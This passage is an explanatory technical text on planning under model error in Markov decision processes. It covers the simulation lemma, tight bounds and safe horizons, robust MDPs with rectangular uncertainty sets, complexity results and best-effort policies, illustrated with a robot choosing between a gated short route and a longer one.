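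How far ahead a planner needs to look depends on the problem. In the random MDPs, every action leads to one of five states chosen at random, so the effects of a single choice probably fade within a few steps. In other problems, distant rewards matter a great deal in some states, and *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) notes that even a few such states can require a high discount factor. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes a method that sets a separate horizon for each state, based on how much model error accumulates around it.

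A shorter horizon helps with scattered errors in the estimates, but not with a danger that the model leaves out entirely. The locked gate is open in the model, so the four-move route through it is better than the six-move route at every discount factor above 0, and the planner still sends the robot to the gate. For the same reason, it still sends the robot along the edge of the cliff.

### When the errors leave the ranking alone

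Optimisation does no harm if the model's errors don't change the ranking of the policies that matter. Suppose every move in the two-route example fails 10% of the time and leaves the robot where it was. The model is wrong about every move, but the planner still chooses the right route, because the short route's expected cost rises only from 4 to 4.4, while the long route's is 6.7.

The loss from choosing policy A when B is really better splits into three parts:

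loss = (how much the model understates A's cost) + (how much it overstates B's cost) − (A's advantage in the model).

At the locked gate, this is 96 + 0 − 2 = 94. If pushes work half the time, it is 1 + 0 − 2 = −1, so there is no loss. Jiang and colleagues use the same split to prove their bound.

In some problems, no error in the transition model can change how the policies rank. Bhamidipaty and colleagues give an example with two states and two actions, in which one action earns a reward of 1 in the first state and the other earns 1 in the second. One policy takes the rewarded action in both states, another takes it only in the first, and a third never takes it. Because the process is equally likely to start in either state, the first policy earns the most, the second earns less, and the third earns nothing, wherever the actions lead. The ranking is therefore correct even under a completely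 wrong transition model.

More often, the ranking of the options is safe from estimation error because their true values are far apart. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in their original simulation and gave these figures for three options with different true values. The separation and the disappointment are in standard deviations of the estimation error.

| Separation between the true values | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
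|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

A planner often makes the wrong choice when the options are close in value, but loses little by it, and rarely does so when they are far apart. Large losses therefore require errors much bigger than the gaps between options, like the error of 96 at the gate, where the gap is 2. The figures also assume that errors are the same size for all three options, which may not hold if the planner has more data on some actions than on others.

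Some learned models seem accurate enough for the policies that planners choose. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) compared a policy's returns in their learned model and in the real task, and found no sign that the policy exploited the model's errors. They attribute this to their method's short simulated runs, which give errors less time to build up. Runs of 500 steps were too inaccurate to learn from. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports small differences between predicted and actual returns in a task where a two-link arm must swing upright, and suggests this was probably because the method planned over a short horizon and replanned at every step.

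These comparisons measure only the first part of the loss, the model's error about the chosen policy. The model might also underestimate the value of a better policy, and a planner who never tries that policy would not discover the error.

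## How to measure how much model error a policy can bear

A planner who doesn't know the true dynamics can't calculate how badly a policy will do, but can calculate how wrong the model would have to be before the policy did badly. In a small MDP, the planner first finds the transitions that the policy uses most, then works out how far each would have to change before another choice became better, and computes the loss beyond that point. The planner then removes transitions one at a time and evaluates the policy again after each removal.

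### Testing the two routes

The visit frequencies show which moves to check. In the two-route example, these are the four moves of the short route. In a larger problem, the planner can estimate the frequencies by simulating many attempts in the nominal model.

The next measure is the switching threshold, the size of error at which the best choice changes. If each push at the sticking gate fails with probability p, the short route takes 3 + 1/(1 − p) moves on average, and the two routes tie at p = 2/3. The threshold differs by state. A robot already at S1 needs 7 moves to go back and take the long route, so it should carry on unless p is above 0.8. From S2, going back takes 8 moves, so the threshold is 6/7, or about 0.86.

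A threshold applies to only one kind of error. If pushes fail independently, the threshold is p = 2/3, and a few trials are enough to rule it out, because at that failure rate three pushes in a row would all succeed less than 4% of the time. But if the gate stays locked for a whole attempt, the threshold is the 1/48 found earlier, which takes far more trials to rule out.

The third step is to compute how much keeping the old policy past the threshold reduces performance. These figures include the cap of 100 moves, which affects only the last two rows.

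| Chance p that a push fails | Short route | Long route | Loss from staying with the short route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 13 | 6 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 65 | 6 | 59 |
| 1 | 100 | 6 | 94 |

The threshold alone would make this policy look safe, since p must rise from 0 to 2/3 before the short route becomes the wrong choice. Most of the damage happens when p is between 0.9 and 1, which is why the last step tests the extreme case by removing transitions altogether.

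To remove a transition, the planner has to specify what happens instead. Here, the robot stays where it is. Removing any one of the four moves on the short route raises the policy's cost from 4 to 100, although the long route has a cost of 6. Removing any one of the six moves on the long route leaves the policy's cost at 4.

The planner can also remove two moves at once. The ten forward moves make 45 pairs. In 15 of them, both moves are on the long route, and the policy still reaches the goal in 4 moves. In 6, both are on the short route, so the policy fails but the long route still works. The other 24 pairs block both routes, so no policy can reach the goal. The number of tests grows quickly with the size of the model, since 1,000 transitions make almost 500,000 pairs.

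Removing moves doesn't reveal every weakness. Two policies that differ only at L3 get identical results in all these tests, because neither ever leaves the short route. To tell them apart, the planner has to redirect a move instead of removing it, for example by making the first move end at L1.

### The simulation lemma

Testing transitions one by one doesn't cover small errors that occur everywhere at once. The simulation lemma gives a general bound on their effect. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced it in 2002 in work on exploration.

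The lemma measures the error in each transition by the total variation distance. This is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event, and it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Let δ be the largest such distance between the model and the world, over all states and actions. If the only error is that pushes at the gate fail with probability p, then δ = p. The lemma says that if all rewards are between 0 and 1, the value of any policy, from any state, differs between the model and the world by at most

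γδ/(1 − γ)².

The proof compares the policy's values after one step. Let P(s′) be the model's probability that the policy goes from s to s′, and V the policy's value in the model. Let T(s′) and W be the same quantities in the world. Subtracting one Bellman equation from the other gives

W(s) − V(s) = γ Σ [T(s′) − P(s′)] V(s′) + γ Σ T(s′) [W(s′) − V(s′)].

The first sum is the effect of the wrong prediction for this step. All values are between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so moving δ of the probability from one place to another changes the average by at most δ/(1 − γ). The second sum is the average of the gaps that remain at the next state. If D is the largest gap at any state, this average is at most D. Therefore

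D ≤ γδ/(1 − γ) + γD,

and solving for D gives the lemma.

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears because an error at a single step can affect all later rewards, and the other because an error occurs at every step. The bound therefore grows roughly with the square of the effective horizon.

### A tighter bound

At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the lemma allows an error of 99. No return can exceed 100, so the bound rules out almost nothing. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the weakness to the recursion, which adds a new error of δ at every step, even after the model and the world have already diverged. After 200 steps with δ = 0.01, the recursion has in effect counted 200% of the probability as misplaced.

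Lobel and Parr instead keep track of the overlap, the share of the probability that the model and the world still place on the same states. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − δ of it, so after t steps the overlap is at least (1 − δ)^t. The model and the world agree about the rewards on the overlapping part. On the rest they can differ by at most 1 per step. The total difference is therefore at most

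Σ γ^t [1 − (1 − δ)^t] = 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ)) = γδ / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − δ))).

(Their paper also allows for errors in the rewards, which this version sets to zero. It measures transition errors on a scale where the maximum is 2, so its ε is twice the δ used here.)

| γ | δ | Simulation lemma | Tight bound | Largest possible return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 4.7 | 10 |
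| 0.99 | 0.01 | 99 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 990 | 91 | 100 |

The two bounds are close when δ is much smaller than 1 − γ. Lobel and Parr show that the original lemma is the best linear approximation to the tight bound for small errors.

They also show that the new bound is the tightest possible without further assumptions, because one simple case reaches it. In that case, a machine earns 1 per step and, according to the model, never breaks. In the world, it has a chance δ of breaking for good after each step. At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the machine is worth 100 in the model but only 50.25 in the world. The chance of breaking acts like extra discounting and roughly halves the effective horizon.

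These bounds apply to the error in a single policy's value. A planner who optimises the wrong model can lose up to twice as much, because the model's estimate may be too low for the best policy and too high for the chosen one.

A loss of almost that size is possible. Suppose a planner must choose between two machines, again with γ = 0.99. Machine A earns 1 at every step, for a value of 100. Machine B earns 1 once and then nothing. The model wrongly gives A a 1% chance of breaking after each step, and B a 1% chance after each step of starting to earn 1 per step permanently. In the model, A is worth 50.25 and B is worth 50.75, so the planner chooses B and loses 99 of a possible 100, even though no transition probability is off by more than 0.01.

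### How far ahead it is safe to plan

The same bound can be used to find how long a horizon a given error permits. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proved that almost any wrong model reverses the ranking of some policies, but it also gives a condition that rules out large reversals. A reversal is larger than ε if one policy is better by more than ε in the model and the other is better by more than ε in the world.

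In such a reversal, the two advantages add up to more than 2ε. Their sum equals the model's error about one policy plus its error about the other, and neither error can exceed the tight bound. If the bound is at most ε, no such reversal can occur. Setting the bound equal to ε and solving for the effective horizon gives the safe horizon:

H = [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2.

For δ = 0.01 and a tolerance of ε = 1, the safe horizon is (2 + √400)/2 = 11 steps. An error of 0.1 shortens it to about 4 steps, and an error of 0.001 lengthens it to about 33. Planning 100 steps ahead with the same tolerance requires every transition to be accurate to within about 0.0001. The paper also gives a simpler, slightly stricter rule, which limits the horizon to less than √(ε/δ), or 10 steps in the first case.

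The formula fits the earlier finding by Jiang and colleagues that planners with little data do better with a short horizon. But a horizon within the limit doesn't guarantee a loss below ε. If two policies are almost tied in the model, the planner may pick the wrong one and lose up to 2ε, and this doesn't count as a reversal larger than ε because the policies' values in the model were so close. Shortening the horizon to satisfy the formula also makes the planner ignore distant rewards.

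### Why the bounds say little about an obstacle

When someone locks the gate, the model still predicts that a push takes the robot to S3, but the robot stays at S2. The predicted and actual outcomes don't overlap, so δ = 1. At γ = 0.99, the tight bound on the error is 99, and the safe horizon for a tolerance of 1 is 2 steps.

This bound is about right for the gate, where the discounted cost of the short route rises by 96, from 3.94 to 100. But a blockage between L4 and L5 also makes δ = 1 and gives the same bound of 99, although it does not raise this policy's cost. Because δ is a maximum over all states and actions, it does not show where the error is.

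Total variation distance also doesn't reflect how far the true next state is from the predicted one. Kara and Yüksel, in *Robustness to Incorrect System Models in Stochastic Control*, point out that if the dynamics are deterministic, any change in the next state, however small, gives the maximum total variation distance. A model that is wrong about a robot's next position by a millimetre then has the same measured error as one that is wrong by several metres.

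The recursion behind the simulation lemma can do better if one doesn't replace its terms with their worst cases. Applying it again and again from the start gives an exact formula for the change in a policy's value:

W(start) − V(start) = γ Σ μ(s, a) Σ [T(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)] V(s′).

Here μ is the policy's visit frequency in the world, the outer sum runs over states and actions, and the inner sum runs over next states. The effect of an error is therefore proportional to how often the policy reaches the state and action where it occurs, and to how much it changes the expected value of the next state.

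At the gate, a failed push leaves the robot 2 moves from the goal instead of 1. If a push fails with probability p = 0.9, the error adds 0.9 moves per push on average. The robot needs 10 pushes on average, so with costs instead of rewards and no discounting, the total cost rises by 9, from 4 to 13.

An estimate based on the planned visit frequency would have been too low, at 0.9, because the robot pushes only once in the nominal model. In the changed model, each failure leads to another push, so the robot uses the faulty transition much more often than planned. Planned frequencies are useful for deciding which transitions to test, but the planner has to re-evaluate the policy in the changed model to measure the harm an error does.

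### The best action can jump while the best value does not

As p passes 2/3, the best first move changes abruptly from S1 to L1, but the expected number of moves under the best policy rises smoothly from 4 to 6 and then stays at 6. Just past the threshold, at p = 0.68, the short route takes only 0.125 more moves on average than the long one.

The same is true of every finite discounted MDP. The simulation lemma bounds the change in any policy's value by an amount that shrinks to zero with δ. The best value can't change by more than this bound either, so the loss from using the policy that was best in the wrong model is at most twice the bound and also shrinks to zero.

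A continuous change can still be steep. The planner with the two machines lost 99% of the possible return to an error of 0.01. Continuity also requires discounting or a cap on the number of moves. If the gate were the only way to the goal and the robot could push forever, the lowest possible cost would grow without limit as p approached 1.

Kara and Yüksel studied how far this holds beyond finite MDPs. For a sequence of models that converge to the truth, they asked separately whether the best cost in the model approaches the best cost in the world, and whether the policy computed from the model approaches the best possible performance when used in the world.

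If the states and actions are finite, the answer to both is yes, as long as the probabilities for every state and action approach the true ones. A planner who tries every action in every state again and again, and estimates the probabilities from the results, therefore gets as close to the optimal policy as desired. (The world has to stay the same in the meantime, of course.)

With infinitely many actions, a model's predicted cost can stay wrong even if its error for each action vanishes. In one of Kara and Yüksel's examples, the actions are the numbers from 0 to 1. The model eventually becomes accurate for any particular action, but at every stage it is still badly wrong about some action close to 1, and that action looks best. The predicted average cost stays at 1.1 per step, while no policy in the world can do better than about 1.42. This resembles the optimiser's curse, but here only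 the prediction is wrong, because the chosen action happens to be as good as any other.

For continuous states, Kara and Yüksel also use a weaker notion of closeness called weak convergence. Under this notion, a prediction is nearly right if it puts the next state near the true one, so an error of a millimetre in a robot's predicted position counts as small. A policy can fail even when the model becomes arbitrarily accurate in this sense.

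In their example, the true process moves to the point 1 and stays there. The model predicts points slightly to the left or right of 1, depending on the action, and these get closer to 1 as the model improves. Starting from 0, the policy is optimal in the model, where its cost is zero. In the small gap around 1, the policy would take an action with a cost of 3, but the model's process never enters that gap. The true process stays in the middle of the gap and incurs a cost of 3 at every step. Improving the model narrows the gap but does not remove this cost.

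The policy that turns back at L3 has the same fault and the same remedy. Kara and Yüksel prove that a policy optimal from every starting point approaches the best possible performance as the model improves. The proof requires bounded, continuous costs, a compact set of actions (roughly, one that is bounded and includes its limits), and transition probabilities that vary continuously with the state and action. The model must also become accurate along any converging sequence of states and actions, which rules out the trouble near action 1.

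### The largest error a given policy tolerates

A planner may care more about staying within a budget than about whether another policy would be better. If the short route must cost no more than 8 on average, the chance of a failed push can be at most 0.8, because 3 + 1/(1 − 0.8) = 8.

*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) automates this calculation for errors in the model of a robot's observations. Its method, Robust Interval Search, takes a fixed policy for a partially observable MDP and an acceptable loss, and returns the largest error that every observation probability can have without the loss exceeding that limit.

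Allowing larger errors can never improve the worst case, so the program can search by repeated halving. It tests an error size halfway between 0 and 1, checks whether the worst loss is acceptable, and keeps halving the interval. For each size, it must find the worst set of observation probabilities. This is feasible because the policies have limited memory. Each policy is a small diagram of nodes, where each node specifies an action and the next observation determines which node follows.

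Kraske and colleagues consider two kinds of error. A "sticky" error depends only on the state and action, like the error from a sensor with a fixed fault. A "non-sticky" error can also depend on what has happened so far. Non-sticky errors include all sticky ones, so a policy's tolerance for non-sticky errors is never higher than its tolerance for sticky ones. However, the non-sticky tolerance is much easier to compute.

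The table shows the tolerance for non-sticky errors on three standard test problems. In Tiger, an agent listens at two doors to work out which one hides a tiger. In Baby, the agent decides when to feed a baby based on its crying. In RockSample, a rover uses a noisy sensor to decide which rocks to collect.

| Problem | Tolerance for a 5% loss | For a 25% loss | For an 85% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 0.003 | 0.015 | 0.047 |
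| Baby | 0.027 | 0.141 | 0.498 |
| RockSample (5 × 5 grid) | 0.141 | 0.706 | 1 |

An error of less than 0.05 in the probabilities can ruin the Tiger policy, while no permitted error can reduce the RockSample policy's value by more than about 35%. To check the results, Kraske and colleagues drew at least 100,000 random sets of extreme errors within the tolerance for each case, and none caused a loss larger than the limit.

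The non-sticky version took about 31 minutes on a RockSample problem with 16,385 states. The sticky version took about three and a half hours of computing time on one with 6,273 states, and failed to finish two Tiger problems with only 14 and 16 states. When both versions finished, the tolerances they found were often close. For example, in a simplified rover problem with an acceptable loss of 10%, the tolerances were 0.101 for non-sticky errors and 0.108 for sticky ones.

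One of their case studies closely resembles the two-route example. A rover can take a short corridor that may contain impassable sand, or a longer path that is always clear. It judges the sand by grain size and texture, both of which it observes unreliably. For an acceptable loss of 20%, the method gave a tolerance of 0.2. In simulations of the worst case, false alarms sent the rover along the longer path more often, but it still arrived. The loss came from cases where the rover judged impassable sand to be safe and got stuck.

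Another case study compares two policies for inspecting parts. One is designed for a machine that is 99% accurate, and the other for a machine that is about 90% accurate. When the machines are as accurate as expected, both policies let through about 1 in 100 faulty parts. The policy designed for the less accurate machine tolerates much more inaccuracy, so a planner who compared only those error rates would miss the main difference between the policies.

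The method has two limits that matter for blocked routes. It gives a single tolerance for all observations, without showing which ones the policy depends on most. It also assumes that anything with probability zero in the nominal model stays impossible. A similar search over transition probabilities that made the same assumption would exclude the locked gate, because the nominal model assigns probability zero to a failed push.

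## How to plan for a set of possible models

A planner may know that the gate sticks but not how often. Suppose each push fails with a fixed probability p, which is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.8. The short route takes 3 + 1/(1 − p) moves on average, which is 5 if p is 0.5 and 8 if p is 0.8. The long route takes 6. The planner can compare the routes in at least three ways.

| Criterion | Short route | Long route | Choice |
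|---|---|---|---|
| Cost at the average probability, p = 0.65 | 5.86 | 6 | Short |
| Average of the two costs | 6.5 | 6 | Long |
| Worst of the two costs | 8 | 6 | Long |

The first criterion wrongly gives an average of 5.86 moves for the short route. A robot that takes this route many times under these conditions needs 6.5 on average, because a bad gate takes more pushes than a good one. A gate with p = 0.5 takes 2 pushes on average and one with p = 0.8 takes 5, so 5 of every 7 pushes are at a bad gate. The failure rate over all pushes is therefore (2 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.8)/7 = 5/7, or about 0.71, and the average number of moves is 3 + 1/(1 − 5/7) = 6.5.

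The average probability would be right if p were redrawn before every push. Each push would then fail with probability 0.65 regardless of what had happened before, and the short route would have an expected cost of 5.86. Redrawing p only at the start of each run to the goal is not enough, because a robot that meets a bad gate still has to make all its pushes at that gate.

The second and third criteria agree here, but they don't always. If p = 0.8 with probability w, the average cost of the short route is 5 + 3w, so the short route has the lower average cost when w is below 1/3. Its worst-case cost is still 8 for any w above zero.

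### Robust Markov decision processes

A robust MDP replaces the single transition model with an uncertainty set U. The planner looks for the policy with the best worst case:

max over π of [ min over P in U of R(π, P) ],

where R(π, P) is the expected return of policy π in model P. With costs, "min" and "max" change places. Researchers often describe this as a game against an imaginary opponent called nature, who sees the policy and then picks the worst model for it.

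The idea goes back to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave. According to Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui published the first efficient methods in 2005. Those methods assume that nature chooses the probabilities for each state and action separately. Writing U(s, a) for the possible distributions of the next state, the robust Bellman equation is

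V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ min over P in U(s, a) of Σ P(s′) V(s′) ].

The only difference from the ordinary equation is the inner minimum, which judges each action by its least favourable distribution.

Robust value iteration solves this equation by repeated sweeps, as before. Suppose p can be anything from 0.5 to 0.8, and start from the correct costs for an open gate, which are 2 at S2 and 1 at S3. In the first sweep, the robot at S2 compares two actions. Going back costs 1 + 3 = 4. Pushing costs

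1 + max over p of [ 2p + 1(1 − p) ] = 1 + 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.8,

because a failed push leaves the robot in the more expensive state, so the worst p is the highest. The new cost at S2 is therefore 2.8. Later sweeps carry the increase back to the start:

| Sweep | Start | S1 | S2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 2.80 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.80 | 3.44 |
| 3 | 4.80 | 4.44 | 3.95 |
| 4 | 5.44 | 4.95 | 4.36 |
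| 5 | 5.95 | 5.36 | 4.69 |
| 6 | 6 | 5.69 | 4.95 |
| Limit | 6 | 7 | 6 |

In the sixth sweep the short route would cost 6.36, so the policy at the start switches to the long route. A robot that ends up at S2 should still push, since going back would cost 8.

With a discount factor γ below 1, each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ, as in ordinary value iteration. The inner minimum makes each sweep slower, but not always by much. Ho and colleagues developed algorithms for several common kinds of set and report that these are often only a logarithmic factor slower than solving an ordinary MDP.

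Grand-Clément also proves that the resulting policy is an ordinary optimal policy for one particular model, provided the set is convex (any mixture of two models in the set is also in it) and closed. In the gate example, that model is p = 0.8. Robust planning can therefore be seen as a systematic way to choose a pessimistic nominal model. The smell-tracking experiments of Heinonen and colleagues also support choosing a pessimistic model, since planning for too much turbulence did less harm than planning for too little.

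### What rectangularity assumes

The assumption that nature chooses separately for each state and action is called (s, a)-rectangularity. Under s-rectangularity, nature chooses separately for each state but jointly for all the actions in that state.

Suppose a robot stands in front of two doors, one of which is locked. An (s, a)-rectangular set allows each door to be locked independently, so it includes the case where both are locked. An s-rectangular set can require that exactly one is locked. Which one it is can depend on the robot's probability of trying each door, but not on the door it actually tries, so a robot that tosses a coin picks the unlocked door half the time, while a robot that always tries the same door may fail every time.

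This is why the two assumptions lead to different kinds of policy. Under (s, a)-rectangularity, the worst distribution for one action has no effect on the others, so a random choice is no better than the best single action, as in an ordinary MDP. Wiesemann and colleagues showed in 2013 that under s-rectangularity, every optimal policy may have to randomise. The optimal probabilities can be irrational even in tiny problems. In an example by Grand-Clément with two states and two actions, the robot should choose the first action with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73.

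Neither assumption allows a link between states. Suppose the long route has a gate too, and a leaking pipe has damaged the hinge of one gate or the other. The planner knows that at most one gate is bad, but a rectangular set that includes the possibility of damage to each gate must also include the case where both are damaged.

Planners accept this because the Bellman equation depends on it. Grand-Clément proves that the robust Bellman equation gives the right answer for every choice of rewards, starting point and discount factor only if the set is s-rectangular, or becomes so once all mixtures of its models are included. If a rectangular set is also closed and convex, one memoryless policy is best wherever the process starts, even if the starting state is random. With other sets, a policy that depends on where the process started can still be best from each fixed starting state, but there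 may be no policy that is also best when the starting state is random.

Rectangular sets particularly suit drifting dynamics, one of the types of error described earlier, because nature may then choose new probabilities at every step. Grand-Clément shows that when nature can see the current state before choosing, any set has the same effect as its rectangular version. What the robot learned at one step may not hold at the next, so memory gives no advantage.

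If the set of models isn't rectangular, testing a policy only in fixed models can miss how badly it does when the model changes over time. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, a process with two states earns a reward of 1 whenever it stays in the same state. One model always sends it to the first state, and the other always sends it to the second. The process earns something in either model or any fixed mixture of them, but if the two models alternate, it changes state at every step and earns nothing.

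### Why general sets are hard

Without rectangularity, even finding the worst case of a single fixed policy can be NP-hard, which means no efficient method is known and probably none exists. Grand-Clément gives a proof adapted from Goh and colleagues.

A traveller moves between n towns joined by one-way roads, starting at home and earning 1 on every visit there, including the first. The traveller makes no decisions, because nature sets the probability of taking each road. The probabilities of the roads out of each town must add up to 1, as always, but in this uncertainty set the probabilities of the roads into each town must add up to 1 too.

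The extra condition means that, in the long run, the traveller spends equal time in every town the journey keeps returning to. The average time between visits home is therefore the number of those towns, which is at most n. In the worst case, visits home are as rare as possible. For a given average gap, the discounted reward is lowest when all gaps are the same length, because discounting makes the gain from an early visit larger than the loss from an equally late one. The discounted reward therefore cannot fall below 1/(1 − γⁿ), its value when the traveller visits home exactly every n steps.

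Nature can achieve this only if the roads allow a tour that passes through every town once before coming home. Computing the worst case is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether such a tour exists, which is the Hamiltonian cycle problem and is NP-hard. The difficulty comes from the condition on incoming roads, which makes the probabilities in each town depend on those in the others.

Rectangular sets are easier. Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, considers sets described by linear inequalities. If such a set is (s, a)-rectangular, a computer can find the worst case of a fixed policy in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. It can also find the best policy in polynomial time if the discount factor is fixed, but no polynomial-time method is known if the discount factor is part of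 the input. Finding one would settle a long-standing question about parity games, a type of two-player game on a graph.

### Building the set from data

The planner can start with an estimate of each probability and include in the set every value close enough to it, with a wider margin where there are fewer observations. If the set contains the true model with probability 95%, the policy's true return is at least the computed worst case with probability 95% or more, because no model in the set gives a return below that worst case.

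Suppose the planner watches n pushes at the gate, and half of them fail. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.5 ± √(1.84/n) for the probability that a push fails.

| Pushes watched | Range for p | Worst cost of the short route | Robust choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.20 to 0.80 | 8.1 | Long |
| 50 | 0.31 to 0.69 | 6.2 | Long |
| 100 | 0.36 to 0.64 | 5.7 | Short |
| 1,000 | 0.46 to 0.54 | 5.2 | Short |

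If p really is 0.5, the short route takes 5 moves on average and is the right choice from the start. The robust planner takes the long route, and so uses one extra move per run, until it has 67 observations.

A guarantee that covers many probabilities needs a wider range for each one. If the model has 20 uncertain probabilities and the planner wants 95% confidence in all of them at once, the range at 100 pushes reaches 0.68, and the long route is again the better choice.

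The calculation also assumes that the pushes are independent. If the gate sticks all day on some days, 100 pushes in one afternoon give little more information than one push.

The choice of distance measure also matters, especially for blockages. Ho and colleagues cover sets based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of the difference between two distributions. By this measure, a model that allows a transition the nominal model rules out is infinitely far away. If the nominal gate always opens, no set of this kind, whatever its size, contains a failed push. Sets based on the Burg entropy, which they also cover, can add new transitions but never remove an existing one completely, so the gate can be very stiff but not locked. Sets based on total variation distance can do both, but they need a radius of 1 at the gate to include the lock. With that radius at every transition,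 nature could block every move, and all policies would look equally bad.

### Building the set from a list of blockages

For obstacles, listing the transitions that could be blocked is often more practical. For each one, the set contains one possibility in which the move works and one in which the robot stays where it is. This set is (s, a)-rectangular, so robust value iteration applies. The set isn't convex, but Grand-Clément shows that (s, a)-rectangular sets don't need to be. If the list contains only the gate, the short route has a worst-case cost of 100 and the long route has a cost of 6, so the robust policy takes the long route.

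The planner has to judge which obstacles to include in the set of models. An obstacle that nobody thought of is missing from the set, just as it was from the nominal model. But once an obstacle is included, its probability doesn't affect the robust planner's choice. If the gate is locked on one day in a thousand, the short route takes about 4.1 moves on average, yet the robust planner still chooses the route that takes 6.

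### The charge of excessive caution

*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone in uncertain wind. The wind doesn't respond to how the drone flies, so planning as if the wind is always the worst possible may be too cautious.

Rectangularity can make the planner even more cautious. Suppose a path has ten gates. Each usually opens at the first push, but a faulty one takes 5 pushes on average. A rectangular set allows all ten to be faulty at once, which would take an average of 50 pushes. If each gate is faulty on 5% of days, independently of the others, this happens about once in ten trillion days. A planner that prepares for this worst case would still choose a 40-move detour over the gates, which usually take only ten pushes.

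One remedy is to limit how many faults the models allow at once. If at most two gates are faulty, the worst case falls to 2 × 5 + 8 = 18 pushes, and the detour is no longer worthwhile. More than two gates are faulty on only 1.2% of days. Grand-Clément discusses a set of this kind under the name "Lightning-Does-not-Strike-Twice".

The limit links the gates, so the set is no longer rectangular. On a path where each gate comes up once, the planner can account for this by adding the number of faults so far to the state. In general, the calculation can be much harder.

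Ho and colleagues use a limit that keeps the set s-rectangular. In each state, the changes to all the actions' probabilities share one budget, so making one action much worse leaves less of the budget for the others. They also mention sets in which all the probabilities depend on a few underlying factors. For instance, the weather might affect every gate on the path.

A planner can also judge policies by their regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a model than the best policy for that model. Suppose the planner considers three possibilities: everything is open, the gate is locked, or both routes are blocked.

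| Route | All open | Gate locked | Both blocked | Worst cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| Long | 6 | 6 | 100 | 100 | 2 |

Both routes have the same worst cost, which occurs when both are blocked. Neither choice causes any regret in that case, and across the other models the long route has the smaller maximum regret. Like worst-case cost, regret depends on which models are in the set and ignores their probabilities. Adding a fourth model in which only the long route is blocked would raise that route's maximum regret to 96 and reverse the choice.

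Regret can also be measured against a baseline, such as the policy already in use. The planner then switches only to a policy that does at least as well as the baseline in every model. If the robot currently takes the long route and p is between 0.5 and 0.6, switching to the short route saves between 0.5 and 1 move, so the switch is safe. If the gate may be locked, the planner keeps the baseline. The drawback is that the calculation must evaluate both policies in the same model, and the worst model for the difference between them may not be the worst for either policy. The robust Bellman equation doesn't find this model because it follows only one policy.

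### Best-effort policies

Robust planning often leaves several policies tied, as in the table above. Abate and colleagues recommend choosing one that is both optimal in the worst case and best-effort. A policy is best-effort if no other policy strictly dominates it. One policy strictly dominates another if it does at least as well in every model in the set and better in at least one.

An MDP with two states and a discount factor of 0.9 illustrates the rule. The reward is 1 per step in the second state and 0 in the first. In the first state, one action leads to the second state with probability ξ, and the other with probability 2ξ. The planner knows only that ξ is between 0 and 0.5.

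| ξ | Return from the first action | Return from the second action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.41 | 2.47 |
| 0.5 | 4.50 | 6.21 |

In the worst case, ξ = 0 and every policy earns nothing, so a robust planner has no reason to prefer either action. The second action is better for every other value of ξ, and always choosing it is the only best-effort policy.

Abate and colleagues prove that a policy with both properties always exists if the set is s-rectangular. They also give an algorithm that finds one with little more computation than robust value iteration.

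The rule would help choose between the two policies that differ only at L3. If the set includes the slip to L1, the policy that turns back at L3 is never better than the one that goes on, and is much worse after a slip. But the rule can't choose between the two routes, because neither dominates the other: the short route is better if everything is open, and the long route is better if only the gate is locked. Best-effort policies therefore avoid needless losses, but robust planning remains just as cautious about the worst case.

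### Averaging over several models

A planner who can estimate how likely each model is can minimise the average cost instead, as in the second criterion at the start of this section. An MDP with several weighted models and a single policy for all of them is called a multi-model MDP. If the gate is locked one day in a thousand, a planner who minimises the average cost correctly chooses the short route.

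Averaging is less cautious but harder to compute. Each model on its own is an ordinary MDP that value iteration solves quickly, but finding the best memoryless policy for all of them together is NP-hard. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a multi-model MDP.

The puzzle is a list of conditions, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and the aim is to satisfy as many as possible. The matching planning problem has one state for each variable, with the actions "true" and "false", and one equally likely model for each condition. In each model, the robot visits the variables in that condition one after another. It earns 1 and stops as soon as an action satisfies the condition, and it earns nothing if none does. A policy with one fixed action per state gives every variable a truth value, and its average return is the share of conditions satisfied. The best such policy therefore solves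 the puzzle, which is NP-hard.

Allowing memory doesn't make the problem easy. The robot then has to work out from experience which model it is in, so the problem becomes a partially observable MDP like the one Ghosh and colleagues described.

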